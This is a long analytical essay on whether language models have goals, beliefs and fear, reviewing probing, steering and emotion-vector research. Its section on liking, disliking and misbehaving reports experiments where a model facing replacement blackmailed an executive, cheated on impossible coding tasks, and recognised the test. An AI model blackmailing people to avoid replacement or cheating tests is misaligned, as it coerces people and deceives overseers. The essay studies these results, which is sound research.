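Scientists often prefer the simpler of two explanations that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates a description. No explanation can be much shorter than the policy, because running the planner on the reward produces the policy. Each of the three explanations in the table needs only the policy and a few extra instructions, so all three are among the simplest possible. Armstrong and Mindermann also proved that reversing the signs in both the true planner and the true reward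 gives an explanation of about the same length. An assistant that relied on simplicity could therefore conclude that she wants the opposite of what she really wants. The proofs assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the true explanation is a single character.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true explanation is much longer than the three in the table, because its account of the planner has to describe a person's biases in detail. It would have to include facts like those from one experiment, in which people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

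People infer one another's aims all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that observation alone can't supply these assumptions. An earlier paper, *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016), shows what a program can infer when such assumptions are built in. The program considers agents with different preferences, beliefs and levels of impatience. One simulated agent eats at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. A standard program would infer that the agent prefers doughnuts, but this one gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the café and gives in to temptation when doughnuts are close by. In another case, where a noodle shop is closed, the agent's detour could mean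 that it is avoiding the doughnuts, or that it wants noodles and believes the shop is open. The program can rank these explanations because it considers only a few kinds of planner, none of them anti-rational.

### The interpretationist reply

Interpretationists deny that the anti-rational explanation is a real alternative. The philosopher Daniel Dennett recommended treating a system as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicting that it will act accordingly. He called this the intentional stance, and held that if it works well enough, the system has those beliefs and desires. On this view, wanting to stay dry consists partly in tending to do what would keep you dry, so a woman who always does this can't secretly want to get wet.

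Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, explain why this does not give desires to everything that moves. A desire to reach the ground explains an apple's fall about as simply as gravity does, but it makes worse predictions in other circumstances. For example, it predicts that an apple resting on a ledge would roll off, which real apples don't do. When a person buys coffee, the competing explanation is cell biology, which is far more complicated and not enough more accurate to justify the added complexity. The Smallville character who organised a Valentine's Day party passes this kind of test. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that without the goal of holding the party, little would connect the character's many conversations that day.

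In 2025 Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman defended an interpretationist account of what language models want. In their view, beliefs and desires exist if they are part of the best theory of behaviour, just as tectonic plates exist because they are part of the best theory of the geological data. They reject the idea that beliefs and desires exist only in a manner of speaking.

The reply succeeds against the anti-rational explanation. Defining a goal-like state as one that selects actions by their expected outcomes also rules that explanation out. If a state selects actions because they are expected to keep the woman dry, it is a goal of staying dry, whether a theorist writes it with a plus or a minus sign. This definition builds some rationality into the word "goal", but it isn't viciously circular, because a system may turn out to have no such state.

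The indifferent explanation is harder to dismiss. A machine could look up each action in an enormous table without representing any outcomes, and an interpretationist who counts only behaviour would have to credit it with goals. The umbrella problem also remains, because the competing explanations are equally rational. An interpretationist can accept that there is sometimes no fact about which is right, but anyone who thinks there is one has a reason to look inside the system.

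Behaviour remains relevant even when a system's internal states can be examined. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues that sorting internal states into beliefs, desires and intentions by their functions requires behavioural evidence. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) observes that nearly every theory of belief and desire involves some combination of internal representations and dispositions to act.

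### A goal on a map

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied both behaviour and activations. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, move one step at a time through text mazes towards a square marked as the goal. The model could see the whole maze and reasoned in writing before each move. The team counted a move as correct if it was on a shortest route.

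The behaviour mostly fitted a goal of reaching the square. Accuracy fell as the mazes got larger and had more walls, but rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start with the goal, made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the team removed the door but left the key, the model picked up the now useless key in only 17 per cent of runs, though 75 per cent of its incorrect moves went towards it. When two shortest routes were available and one passed a useless key, the model collected the key in 67.3 per cent of runs. The team suspects that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Judging from behaviour alone, the model could have a second goal of collecting keys, a belief that keys are useful or a habit of approaching them.

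To find out what the model represented, the team trained probes to predict the contents of each square from activations recorded just before the written reasoning. In 11-by-11 mazes, a small neural network probe identified 75.7 per cent of the squares, compared with 39.1 per cent for a linear probe. The neural network probe located walls only roughly but placed the goal, on average, less than two steps from its true position.

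The team could then judge each move against the map that the probe had recovered. On average, 82.5 per cent of moves were correct on that map, compared with about 87 per cent in the real maze. Of the moves that were wrong in the real maze, 57.9 per cent were correct on the recovered map, which suggests that many of the errors came from a poor map rather than a weak goal. But two of the four possible moves are often equally good, so some matches would occur by luck, which makes the figure hard to interpret. The probe may also have introduced some of the mistakes in the map.

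A separate decoder predicted the next ten moves at once from the activations. Its accuracy on the next move was 41.5 per cent before the reasoning and 66.5 per cent after it. Before the reasoning, it got the first five moves all correct 7.3 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.1 per cent for random guessing. The activations seem to contain a rough plan, although random guessing is an easy standard to beat because routes often continue in the same direction.

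The evidence that the model uses these states is weaker. The team copied in activations from a maze with the goal or the agent in a different place. This changed the model's choices only when they copied every layer at once, either at the text of the maze or just before the answer. Changing a single layer at the positions where they had trained the probes had no effect.

### Knowing the better move and making the worse one

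Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, looked for a state closer to action, an estimate of how good each available move is. They tested three models on two tasks. In Grid, the model crosses a small maze but sees only the squares next to it, so it has to remember the rest. In WebShop, it searches a simulated online shop for a product that fits a customer's request. The models often went back and forth without making progress. Qwen2.5-7B did this at some point in 81.2 per cent of its Grid runs and reached the goal in 12.6 per cent.

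To train the probes, the researchers needed a measure of each action's value. In Grid, they used the length of the shortest remaining route, given what the model had seen so far. In WebShop, they had the model continue 40 times from each possible click on a product and averaged its final scores. Linear probes on the middle layers could predict which action was better. In Grid, the probes succeeded even when the agent had to move away from the goal to get around an obstacle, so they were not just tracking straight-line distance.

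The models often chose the worse action when the probe ranked the better one first. With Qwen2.5-7B in Grid, the probe identified the best move in about 98 per cent of states, while the model chose it in about 41 per cent. The reverse, where the model was right and the probe wrong, occurred in at most 1.8 per cent of Grid states and in 8.3 to 12.7 per cent of WebShop states. Luo and colleagues call this pattern value-policy dissociation. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap between what a model represents and what it does.

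| Task and model | Model wrong, probe right | Result without steering | Result with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.3% of states | 14% reach the goal | 30% |
| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 37.5% | 58% | 64% |
| Grid, Qwen2.5-32B | 34.2% | 59% | 68% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-7B | 43.9% | Mean score 0.473 | 0.501 |
| WebShop, GPT-OSS-20B | 39.8% | 0.417 | 0.458 |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-32B | 39.8% | 0.358 | 0.452 |

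If the models chose actions by the quantity that the probe decoded, steering along the probe's direction should have changed their choices. Steering at the strength the probe implied had little effect. Stronger steering changed their choices at some layers, but not consistently.

A method called Natural Value Transport was more successful. It learns how activations change when an action's value changes. In Grid, it used pairs of situations that differed only in whether a particular square was blocked. It fitted a matrix *B* so that *B*Δ*v* came as close as possible to Δ*h*, where Δ*v* is the difference in the actions' values between the two situations and Δ*h* is the difference in activations. Adding the corresponding *B*Δ*v* to the activations to steer the model toward an action shifted its choices more consistently, especially in the later layers. Neither random vectors of the same size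 nor a version trained on shuffled pairs reproduced the pattern.

A toy example shows how the two directions can differ. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, where the first is the value of an action plus a background quantity and the second is the background quantity alone. The best probe for the value subtracts the second number from the first, so its direction is (1, −1). But when the value rises by 1, only the first number changes, so the activation moves in the direction (1, 0). Steering along the probe's direction would also lower the background quantity, which might have other effects.

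For the steering results in the table, a controller used the probe to decide which action was better and Natural Value Transport to push the model towards it. Performance improved in all six cases. In Grid, the researchers also replaced any move into a known obstacle with the best valid move according to the probe, so steering may not explain the whole improvement there.

### Which state is the goal

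These experiments involve three things that people might call a goal. A model can encode the content of a goal, such as where the square is. It can also encode how well each action would achieve that goal. Finally, something can make the model choose actions because they lead to the goal.

To count as a goal, an internal state must do more than encode the goal's content. GPT-OSS-20B's activations encode roughly where the goal square is, but this is information about the maze, and a model told to keep away from the square would need it too.

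An internal state doesn't count as a goal just because it encodes the value of an action. Someone watching a game of chess may see White's best move while hoping that White loses. That person has a belief about what would help White but doesn't share White's goal. Luo and colleagues chose the measure of value themselves, using the distance to the goal or the score in the shop, so their probes show that the models represent what would serve the task, but not whether the models have the goal of completing it.

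An internal state counts as a goal if it influences the model's actions according to their outcomes. A vector that always made "left" more likely would also influence the model's actions, but it would be closer to a reflex. Natural Value Transport does not meet this condition by itself, because the researchers' controller decided which action to favour and when to push the model towards it. It does show that the part of the model that selects actions responds to differences in value, which gives researchers a place to look for a goal-like state.

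To test whether an internal state is a goal, a researcher could copy it from a run in which the maze's goal is at square A into a run in which it is at square B, leaving the text of the maze unchanged. If the state is the model's goal, the model should head for A. If she then puts a wall in the way, a model with a goal should go round it, while one that had only received a plan would probably walk into it. She would also need to check that the copied state hadn't simply made the model believe that the square marked as the goal was at A. She could do this by asking the model where the marked square is, since changing only its goal shouldn't change the answer.

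Poor choices do not prove that a model has no goal. As Meacham and Weisberg note, a dieter who gives in to temptation knowingly acts against their own interest, but few people would conclude that they never wanted to lose weight. Still, a goal must have its usual effects fairly often, so Qwen2.5-7B's poor record in Grid makes it a weak candidate for having a goal. GPT-OSS-20B is a stronger candidate because it succeeded with the key and the door.

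### The form and meaning of a goal

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, also argue that goals control rational behaviour, and that they combine systematically with other goals and with knowledge of the world. These two properties help distinguish goals from related states such as desires, which may have no effect on what someone does, and habits, which may persist when they serve no purpose. Abel and Ho do not intend the properties as a strict definition.

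Psychologists separate goals from habits with a devaluation test, which makes a once-rewarding outcome unrewarding. If a rat has learned to find water in a maze and the experimenter moves the water, the rat should soon stop running to the old place if it has a goal. Removing the door from Arghal and colleagues' maze was a similar test, because it made the key useless. The model had collected the key in every run but now did so in only 17 per cent, so it had mostly been treating the key as a means of getting through the door. The remaining 17 per cent looks more like habit, although the model might also collect the key if it mistakenly believed the key might still be useful.

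Abel and Ho borrow a distinction from linguistics between the form of a goal and its meaning. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, the form is a set of numbers attached to situations and actions. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself. The numbers get their meaning from the preferences they represent among policies, or ways of behaving, and different numbers can represent the same preferences. "Eat out less" and "cook at home more" differ in form but call for much the same behaviour. The second may be easier to plan with, since thinking of one dish to cook is simpler than listing the restaurants to avoid.

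A small change in the form of a reward can also change its meaning. Suppose a runner training for a marathon gives herself a point for each unit of speed she gains over the previous day. If her speeds go 10, 11, 10, 11, she earns a point every time she returns to 11, so she can earn the most points by slowing down and speeding up forever. If she also loses a point for each unit of speed she drops, the cycle earns her nothing. Her total then depends only on her first and last speeds, and the points no longer change her original goal.

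To tell whether two models have the same goal, researchers should compare the behaviour that each model's internal state would promote across many situations, rather than the models' internal numerical values.

Some goals can't be expressed as a standard reward function. Suppose an agent passes through two rooms, turning left or right in each, and its goal is to turn the same way both times. In the second room, a left turn should earn more reward than a right turn if the agent turned left in the first room, and less if it turned right. A standard reward function can't do this because it depends only on the current room and the current turn. A researcher who looked only for a reward attached to each situation would wrongly conclude that the agent had no goal.

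Preferences about policies don't solve the umbrella problem. The woman who expects sun but hates rain may prefer the same policies as the woman who is unsure about the weather. Abel and Ho's account takes the probabilities in the agent's world as given, so it can identify a goal only after someone has settled what the agent believes.

Another test is whether the states combine the way goals do. Abel and Ho describe a rat that might want a big piece of cheese and a small blue one on the left, or the same big piece and a small pink one on the right. Averaging the two routes sends the rat straight up the middle, where it misses both small pieces, while combining the two goals sends it to all three pieces. A researcher who had found a state for each goal in a model could try activating both at once. If the model took the middle route, the states would encode routes. If it worked out a new route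 that collected all the cheese, she would have much better reason to call the states goals.

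## When an internal state counts as fear

Some theories treat fear as only a combination of belief and desire. An engineer's fear that a bridge will collapse, for example, might be just her belief that it could collapse and her desire that it not. If these theories are right, a researcher who has found the relevant belief and goal in a model has also found its fear. Other theories treat fear as an additional state with its own effects. What a researcher should look for in a network, and what would count as not finding it, therefore depends on the theory.

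### Four theories of fear

In the 1980s the philosophers Robert Gordon and Wayne Davis defended versions of the combined view, on which fearing that a bridge will collapse is, roughly, being uncertain whether it will and wanting it not to. Davis distinguished this from being in a state of fear, which on his account also involves involuntary arousal. Without the arousal requirement, a researcher would look for a belief-like state that the outcome will occur, held with less than full confidence, and a goal-like state of avoiding it. She would not expect a third state.

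The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux studied how rats learn to react defensively to a signal of danger, and traced these reactions to circuits in the amygdala, a small region deep in the brain. In *As soon as there was life, there was danger* (2022), he argues that these should be called defensive survival circuits rather than fear circuits. He reserves "fear" for a conscious feeling, which he attributes to the cortex. Part of his evidence is that threats shown too briefly for people to notice still activated the amygdala and produced bodily responses, but people reported no fear.

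Not everyone accepts this use of the word. According to *Tonic immobility and phenomenal consciousness in animals*, Michael Fanselow uses "fear" for the activation of the defensive system itself. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* criticises LeDoux for treating verbal reports as the best evidence of emotion, which leaves him close to the early behaviourists on animals and infants. Verbal reports would be an even worse standard for a language model, which learned to write about fear from people's descriptions of it. Consciousness is a separate question, so only LeDoux's account of the defensive circuit matters here. According to his list, quoted in *The risks of unconcern*, such a circuit responds to a threat by prioritising some responses, inhibiting other activities, focusing attention on relevant signals, engaging motivation, and leading to learning and new memories.

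David Anderson and Ralph Adolphs proposed a definition of emotion that covers very different animals. As *Animal emotion* reports, they define an emotion as an internal state of the central nervous system that causes physiological, behavioural and cognitive responses, and perhaps subjective ones. *Integrative Model of Human-Animal Interactions* lists the four features they use to recognise an emotion: it is positive or negative, it can be weak or strong, it tends to outlast its trigger, and different situations can trigger the same one.

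Researchers have tested flies for these features without asking whether flies feel anything. *Behavioural and neurogenetic evidence for emotion primitives in the fruit fly Drosophila* describes flies whose movements around an open arena changed more the longer they had been isolated or mechanically shocked. The researchers gave most treatments before the test, so those effects also outlasted their causes. *Comparative neuroanatomy of emotion expression* describes wiring that would produce such a pattern. Many kinds of stimulus feed into one state ("fan-in"), which coordinates many kinds of response ("fan-out").

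Lisa Feldman Barrett argues that the brain assembles each instance of fear from the situation and from concepts it has learned. On her theory, fear has no fixed pattern, so two instances need not share any core features.

| Theory | What to look for in a network |
|---|---|
| Belief plus aversion | An uncertain belief and a goal of preventing the outcome, with no effects beyond what these two produce |
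| Defensive survival circuit | A state that threats trigger and that gives defensive responses priority over other activities |
| Central state with functional features | One state that many kinds of threat raise, that varies in strength, outlasts its trigger and changes many responses |
| Constructed category | Different states on different occasions, each produced partly by the model's concept of fear |

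Under the working definition, a state is fear-like if a threat sets it off and it changes how the subject handles later information. This definition is closest to the theories in the second and third rows. Failure to find a single pattern would count against those two theories, but Barrett's theory predicts it. To support her theory, a researcher would have to show that the concept of fear helps produce the varied states.

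### From stories to an "afraid" vector

The best-understood fear direction comes from the study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by Sofroniew and colleagues. For each of 171 emotion words, the model wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics, or 205,200 stories in all. The prompt banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the emotion through behaviour, bodily sensations, dialogue and thoughts. In one "afraid" story, an employee training a new colleague prints the wrong materials three times and feels her chest tighten.

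The team computed a first version of each emotion vector by doing the averaging described earlier on each story's activations from the 50th token on, by which point the emotion should be apparent. To remove influences unrelated to emotion, they also recorded activations on deliberately unemotional dialogues, found the directions along which these varied most, and took enough of them to account for half the variation. They then removed each emotion vector's components along those directions.

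This cleaning can remove signs of topic or format, but not anything that regularly accompanies fear in fiction, such as shaking hands. Taking the vector as evidence that the model is afraid is also circular, because the stories got their labels from the word in the prompt. It is circular in the same way to cite the finding that the "afraid" vector makes words such as "panic" and "terror" more likely. Both results support the more modest claim that the model has a concept of fear and represents it as a direction.

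Grouping the vectors by similarity gave a less predictable result. When the researchers divided them into ten groups, "afraid" and "terrified" fell into a group of 41 emotions that also included "surprised", "amazed", "puzzled" and "embarrassed". This weakly supports the idea that a model's own category might be closer to alarm at anything unexpected than to fear. However, the vectors within the group still differ, and the researchers chose the number of groups.

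### Rising doses

The researchers then tested whether the vectors respond to danger itself or only to frightened language. They wrote a message in which a user says they took Tylenol for back pain, and changed only the number of milligrams. At more dangerous doses, the "afraid" vector was more active just before the model's reply, and the "calm" vector was less active.

In another version, the user cheerfully says the pain is gone and asks for help getting more Tylenol. The "terrified" vector was more active when the dose was 8,000 milligrams than when it was 1,000, although the wording was otherwise identical. The difference appeared only in the later layers, after the model had combined the number with the rest of the message.

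The story labels did not guarantee these results. A vector that detected tight chests and trembling would not have changed with the dose, and one that tracked the user's mood would have stayed low in the second version. The results therefore show more than the fear-word probe described earlier. But a state that meant only "this person is in danger" would rise with the dose too, and that state would be a belief. The model was also about to write a worried reply, so the vector could have been helping to set that reply's tone.

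### Liking, disliking and misbehaving

To find out what the vectors do, the team ran their preference experiment on pairs drawn from 64 activities. Without steering, the model strongly preferred being "trusted with something important to someone" (an Elo score of 2465) to helping to defraud elderly people (583). The more an activity activated the "blissful" vector, the higher it tended to score, with a correlation of 0.71. For "hostile" the correlation was −0.74. The researchers then steered the model with 35 vectors to test whether these correlations predicted the effects of steering. Steering with "blissful" raised scores by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. Across the 35 vectors, a vector's correlation with preference closely predicted its steering effect (*r* = 0.85).

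The predictions could have failed, since steering along a direction the model never used would not have changed its choices. But their success is poor evidence for fear as a separate state. A vector's link to preference depended largely on how pleasant the emotion was, as one would expect if steering simply made an activity more or less attractive. The steering was also strong, at half the typical size of the model's activations. When the researchers asked the model to describe defrauding elderly people while steering it with "blissful" at that strength, it wrote about spreading happiness and did not mention fraud. Some of the changes in preference may therefore have occurred because the model misread the options.

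The experiments on misbehaviour used much weaker steering. In one scenario, the model plays an email assistant that learns it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The experiment used an early version of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version recognised the test so often that it didn't blackmail anyone. Without steering, the model blackmailed the executive in 22 per cent of runs. Steering towards "desperate" at a strength of 0.05 raised this to 72 per cent, and steering away from "calm" raised it to 66 per cent. Steering away from "desperate" or towards "calm" reduced it to zero.

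The pattern was similar in seven coding tasks with impossible requirements. The model cheated in about 5 per cent of runs when the team steered it against "desperate", rising to about 70 per cent when they steered it towards "desperate". In one task, the model steered towards "desperate" cheated without any sign of emotion in its writing. This counts against the suggestion that the vector merely makes the model write like a desperate character, because steering changed the model's choice without changing its style.

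None of these main results involves the "afraid" vector. Steering towards "afraid" made the model harsher with users, and its effect on flattery varied with the strength of the steering. Of the vectors with a clear effect on blackmail, "nervous" is the most closely related to "afraid", and its effect was the opposite of that of "desperate". Steering against "nervous" increased blackmail, and the model wrote confidently and with few moral reservations. A person under threat may be both desperate and nervous, so a single quantity called "threat response" would hide two opposing influences. *Functional Emotion Without Character* likewise describes fear as a family of context-dependent states with no single fixed vector.

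### A state that comes and goes

Fear in people lasts beyond the danger, so someone who has just escaped a fire is still jumpy when they turn to another task. The emotion vectors instead track whichever emotion is relevant to the current or upcoming words. They do not persistently track the state of any one character, including the assistant. If the model writes a story, the vectors track the emotions of the story's characters and may return to the assistant's emotions at the end.

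Some emotional information carries over from earlier text. In one test, a user says that a marriage has lately been "really hard" or "really good", then describes an anniversary party in identical words. In the later layers, activation of the "happy" vector differed most between the two versions near the start of the party description. The difference was small through the rest of the description and marked just before the reply. In other texts, a mention of a person reactivated the vector for the emotion the text had earlier given that person.

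Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that a model may retrieve an emotion from earlier text when needed, instead of keeping it active throughout. They doubt that persistence is a fair requirement for a transformer, which can attend to any earlier position. This is reasonable, because a state that the model rebuilds at every word could have the same effects as one that stayed active. But the model would have to rebuild it even after the topic changed. Fear that appears only when the text makes it relevant would not affect an unrelated task, such as filling in an insurance form.

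### Concepts of emotion or emotions

In June 2026, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross argued in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* that the study had found only concepts. They hold that emotions serve to interpret a situation in light of a person's concerns and to reorganise the person's processing in response. Fear narrows attention to the threat, speeds up decisions about it, strengthens memory for it and prepares the person to escape. These changes last for the episode and then fade. Goldenberg and Gross think an emotion requires neither a body nor conscious feeling, and that even a group of people can have one if a danger narrows the group's attention and speeds up its decisions.

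They credit the model with some interpretation because its vectors respond flexibly to context, but they object that the vectors are too consistent. Brain-scan studies have not found that each emotion reliably activates its own region, and patterns vary between people and occasions. A uniform fear vector therefore seems to them closer to the meaning of a word than to an emotion.

This argument is weaker than it seems. Each vector is an average over 1,200 stories, so it is a single vector however much the stories differ. The activations on particular occasions may vary a great deal and still share one direction. Anderson and Adolphs would also expect consistency from a central state that many threats can trigger. Consistent vectors are compatible with either a concept or an emotion, so we have to decide between the two by looking at what the vectors do.

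The objection is strongest for the second function. Goldenberg and Gross say that each pass through the network has a fixed computational structure, and that the vectors influence the output as any other feature of the context would. They conclude that nothing narrows attention, speeds up decisions or shifts motivation.

The model's weights and sequence of layers do not change, but how much each position takes from earlier positions depends on the activations. A fear-like state could therefore make the model draw more on threatening passages and less on the rest. Each token needs about the same amount of computation, but such a state could also make a model that reasons in writing decide after fewer words. Sofroniew and colleagues did not measure either effect, so their study does not show whether steering reorganises processing. They also steered throughout the blackmail evaluation, so they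 imposed the lasting effect in those runs. Steering for one paragraph and then stopping would show whether any effect continues without it.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Sofroniew and colleagues call their vectors representations of emotion concepts. They use "functional emotions" to mean behaviour that such representations produce and that is modelled on how people act under the influence of an emotion. They add that the distinction between this and human emotion may not matter for understanding what a model will do. That may be right for predicting blackmail, but the distinction matters a good deal for deciding whether fear is a third kind of state alongside belief and goal, because a concept can influence what a model writes without changing how it handles later evidence.

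*Functional Emotion Without Character* also calls for evidence that a state tracks the system's own history and circumstances, not just the emotions in human writing. A few transcripts suggest such tracking. In a long coding session, the "desperate" vector became more active when the model noted that it had used 501,000 tokens and still had work to do. It also rose as the model's solutions failed their tests, and fell once a cheat passed them. But the model had read or written about all these events, and a story about a programmer on a deadline might produce the same rise. Researchers could settle this by presenting the same log once as the model's own work and once as someone else's, then comparing the vector's activity.

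### Results from open models

Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the first half of the study on Gemma 2 27B, a Google model not yet trained as an assistant. Hollowell used the same 171 words and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write a new set of 205,200 stories. The main axis among the vectors separated pleasant emotions from unpleasant ones, and its correlation with human ratings was 0.72, compared with 0.81 in Claude. For arousal, the intensity of an emotion, the correlation was 0.67, compared with 0.66 in Claude. Hollowell does not count arousal as replicated, because the result held only with the full list of words and in late layers.

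The replication also shows that this structure proves little. The pleasantness axis already had a correlation of 0.48 in the model's starting token vectors, before any layer had processed the text, so much of the arrangement comes from the vocabulary. At least 52 per cent of the emotion vectors reached their highest activation on tokens with no conceptual content of their own. About a third of the emotions also changed groups when Hollowell repeated the grouping from a different random start, which is another reason not to rely on the group that joined fear with surprise.

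Hollowell's test on situations was less successful. It used 12 scenarios that suggest an emotion without naming it, such as a break-in while the user's phone is dying, and the matching vector never scored highest. After correcting for the vectors' different baselines, Hollowell found the matching one among the top 15 every time, but treats this only as a clue because the correction came after the test had failed. Hollowell also measured at the end of the user's message, where the signal had been weaker in Claude as well.

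Hollowell did no steering, but *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that steering with emotion vectors changed the behaviour of open models at every size tested, from 124 million to 3 billion weights. Some of the changes had little to do with emotion. Qwen models began to produce Chinese tokens, and a Gemma model trained to follow instructions produced emoji. Such side effects make it harder to attribute a change in behaviour to the emotion the vector is named after.

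Claude wrote all the stories in Hollowell's replication, so the two models' results might agree partly because both were tested on Claude's portrayal of how frightened people behave. Repeating the replication with stories written by people or by a different model would test this.

### Fear against belief plus aversion

None of these experiments rules out the theory that fear is an uncertain belief combined with an aversion. A test would have to hold constant the probability of the feared outcome and what is at stake, strengthen the supposed fear state, and check whether a change in either belief or aversion could explain all the effects.

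Suppose a model manages a bridge that, according to its instructions, has a 10 per cent chance of collapsing tonight. Keeping the bridge open earns 1 point if it stands and loses 4 if it collapses, and closing it earns nothing. The expected score for keeping it open is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5 points, so the model keeps it open. A researcher then adds the "afraid" vector, and the model closes the bridge.

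She can't yet conclude that the model is in a separate state of fear, because it would also close the bridge if the vector had raised its degree of belief in a collapse above 0.2, or if it now treated a collapse as a loss of more than 9 points. As in the umbrella problem, she needs other measurements that would come out differently under each explanation.

She offers the model a side bet that wins 4 points if the bridge collapses and loses 1 if it stands. The bet has no effect on the bridge, and it is worth taking only if the probability of collapse is above 0.2. Next, she tells the model that a sensor has detected a creak. According to the instructions, the sensor detects creaks on 60 per cent of nights when a bridge collapses and on 30 per cent of other nights, so a creak should double the odds of collapse. Finally, once the night has passed safely, she stops steering and gives the model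 an unrelated job with its own stated risks.

| What the vector changed | Keeps the bridge open | Takes the bet on collapse | Probability of collapse before and after a creak | Next job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | No | 0.10, then 0.18 | As usual |
| Belief: collapse now has a probability of 0.25 | No | Yes | 0.25, then 0.40 | As usual |
| Aversion: a collapse now counts as losing 10 points | No | No | 0.10, then 0.18 | As usual |
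| Both | No | Yes | 0.25, then 0.40 | As usual |
| A separate fear-like state | No | Either | The odds more than double | More cautious than usual |

The creak is the most informative measurement. The effect of evidence on a degree of belief can be written as

ln(odds after) = ln(odds before) + *w* ln(2),

where 2 is how many times more common creaks are before a collapse, and *w* is the weight that the model gives the evidence. An ideal reasoner has *w* = 1. Raising the model's belief in a collapse changes only the first term on the right, and raising its aversion changes neither. If the frightened engineer hears every creak as a crack, her *w* is above 1. With *w* = 2, a creak would take the probability from 0.10 to 0.31.

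A model that had become confused or excitable might overreact to any evidence. The researcher should therefore also give the model reassuring evidence, such as a quiet sensor, and evidence about something harmless, such as whether a parcel will arrive. Fear should increase the weight the model gives to threatening evidence, reduce the weight it gives to reassuring evidence, and not affect the weight it gives to evidence about the parcel.

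Measuring attention takes more care. Sensor reports are more useful to a model with a stronger belief or a greater aversion, so it has good reason to read them more closely even without fear. Closer reading would be a sign of fear only if the reports could no longer help, for example after the model had irrevocably closed the bridge.

A defender of belief plus aversion could reply that the vector changed a different belief, such as how reliable the sensor is. The researcher can check this by offering bets on what the sensor will report on nights of each kind. If those bets match the stated 60 and 30 per cent while *w* is still above 1, the reply fails. The defender could keep proposing other changed beliefs, and enough of them would fit any results, much as any reward can be made to fit by assuming a strange enough planner. To prevent this, the researcher should fit each explanation to some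 of the measurements and use it to predict the rest. If the strength of one fear-like state predicts the results for creaks, quiet sensors and the next job, while the defender needs a new belief for each, the fear-like state is the better explanation.

The steering needs controls, and *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) offers a useful design. Researchers inject a pleasant-or-unpleasant direction at set doses, scaled to the size of each model's activations, and also generate random directions. For the bridge, the doses should be low enough that the model can still repeat the stated odds. "Sad" and "surprised" would be good comparisons. "Sad" is unpleasant without being a response to threat. If "surprised" had the same effects as "afraid", "alarm" would be a better name for the state than "fear".

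The blackmail experiments hint at what such a test might find. Most of their results fit belief plus aversion, since a model that was surer of being replaced, or minded it more, would have more reason to use its leverage. But with strong steering towards "angry" or away from "calm", the model sometimes told the whole company about the affair. Doing so gave up its leverage, so a stronger wish to survive does not explain it. The model may have acquired a goal of punishing the executive, or the steering may have disrupted its planning. The experiments did not fix the odds or the stakes, so their results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

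Even a clear steering result would show only what the state does once someone has raised it. To find out whether threats raise it, the researcher could tell the unsteered model about a fire in another city, which has no bearing on the bridge. If the news increased the weight the model gave to creaks, and deleting the "afraid" direction brought the weight back to 1, she would have found a state that threats set off and that changes how the model handles later information. If the weight stayed at 1, the model could still believe that the bridge might collapse and have the goal of preventing it, but the test would have found no separate state of fear.

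## What evidence could show that beliefs and drives are distinct

A model could pass separate tests for belief, goal and fear without having three kinds of state, because the state that passes as a belief might also pass as a goal. To show that beliefs and goals are distinct, a researcher has to change one without changing the other.

### From decodable to role

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) separates three easily confused claims about an internal state. The weakest is that a probe can decode some information from it. A stronger claim is that the model uses the information, so removing or changing it alters what the model computes later. The strongest is that the state plays a particular role.

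Suppose a probe can tell from activations in the haulage firm's model, described earlier, whether a bridge is closed. If altering those activations sends a lorry another way, the model uses them for something. They might be a belief about the bridge, a goal of avoiding it, or a push towards the word "tunnel", since altering any of these would reroute the lorry. The steering results for the "desperate" vector likewise show that the model uses the vector, but not which kind of state it is.

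The same gaps appear in research on brains. Neuroscientists can decode the category of object a person is looking at from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predict how the person will categorise it. In zebra finches, temporarily silencing one song region disrupts singing at once, but birds recover from the deficit caused by destroying it. Sudden silencing also disrupts downstream circuits, so the loss of song doesn't show what the region itself does. Hu and colleagues recommend stating in advance what operation a component performs, then working out which quantities an intervention should change and which it should leave unchanged, and a test of distinctness depends on the unchanged ones.

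### A double dissociation for beliefs and goals

In *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, Bullinaria describes two people who developed reading problems. One, KT, could read every regular word and every invented word but only 47 per cent of irregular words. The other, WB, could read 90 per cent of real words but not even the simplest invented ones. Either case alone would be weak evidence of separate abilities, since the task the person did worse on might just be harder. Together they form a double dissociation, from which many psychologists concluded that readers have one route for spelling rules and another for whole words.

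An experiment to separate beliefs from goals needs a more careful design, because both affect action. The earlier tasks of routing lorries and placing a film crew can be used for this if the crew can use a quarry when there is traffic on the bridge.

| Model's belief | Job: cross the river | Job: film an empty bridge | "Is the bridge open today?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge is open | Send the lorry to the bridge | Send the crew to the quarry | Yes |
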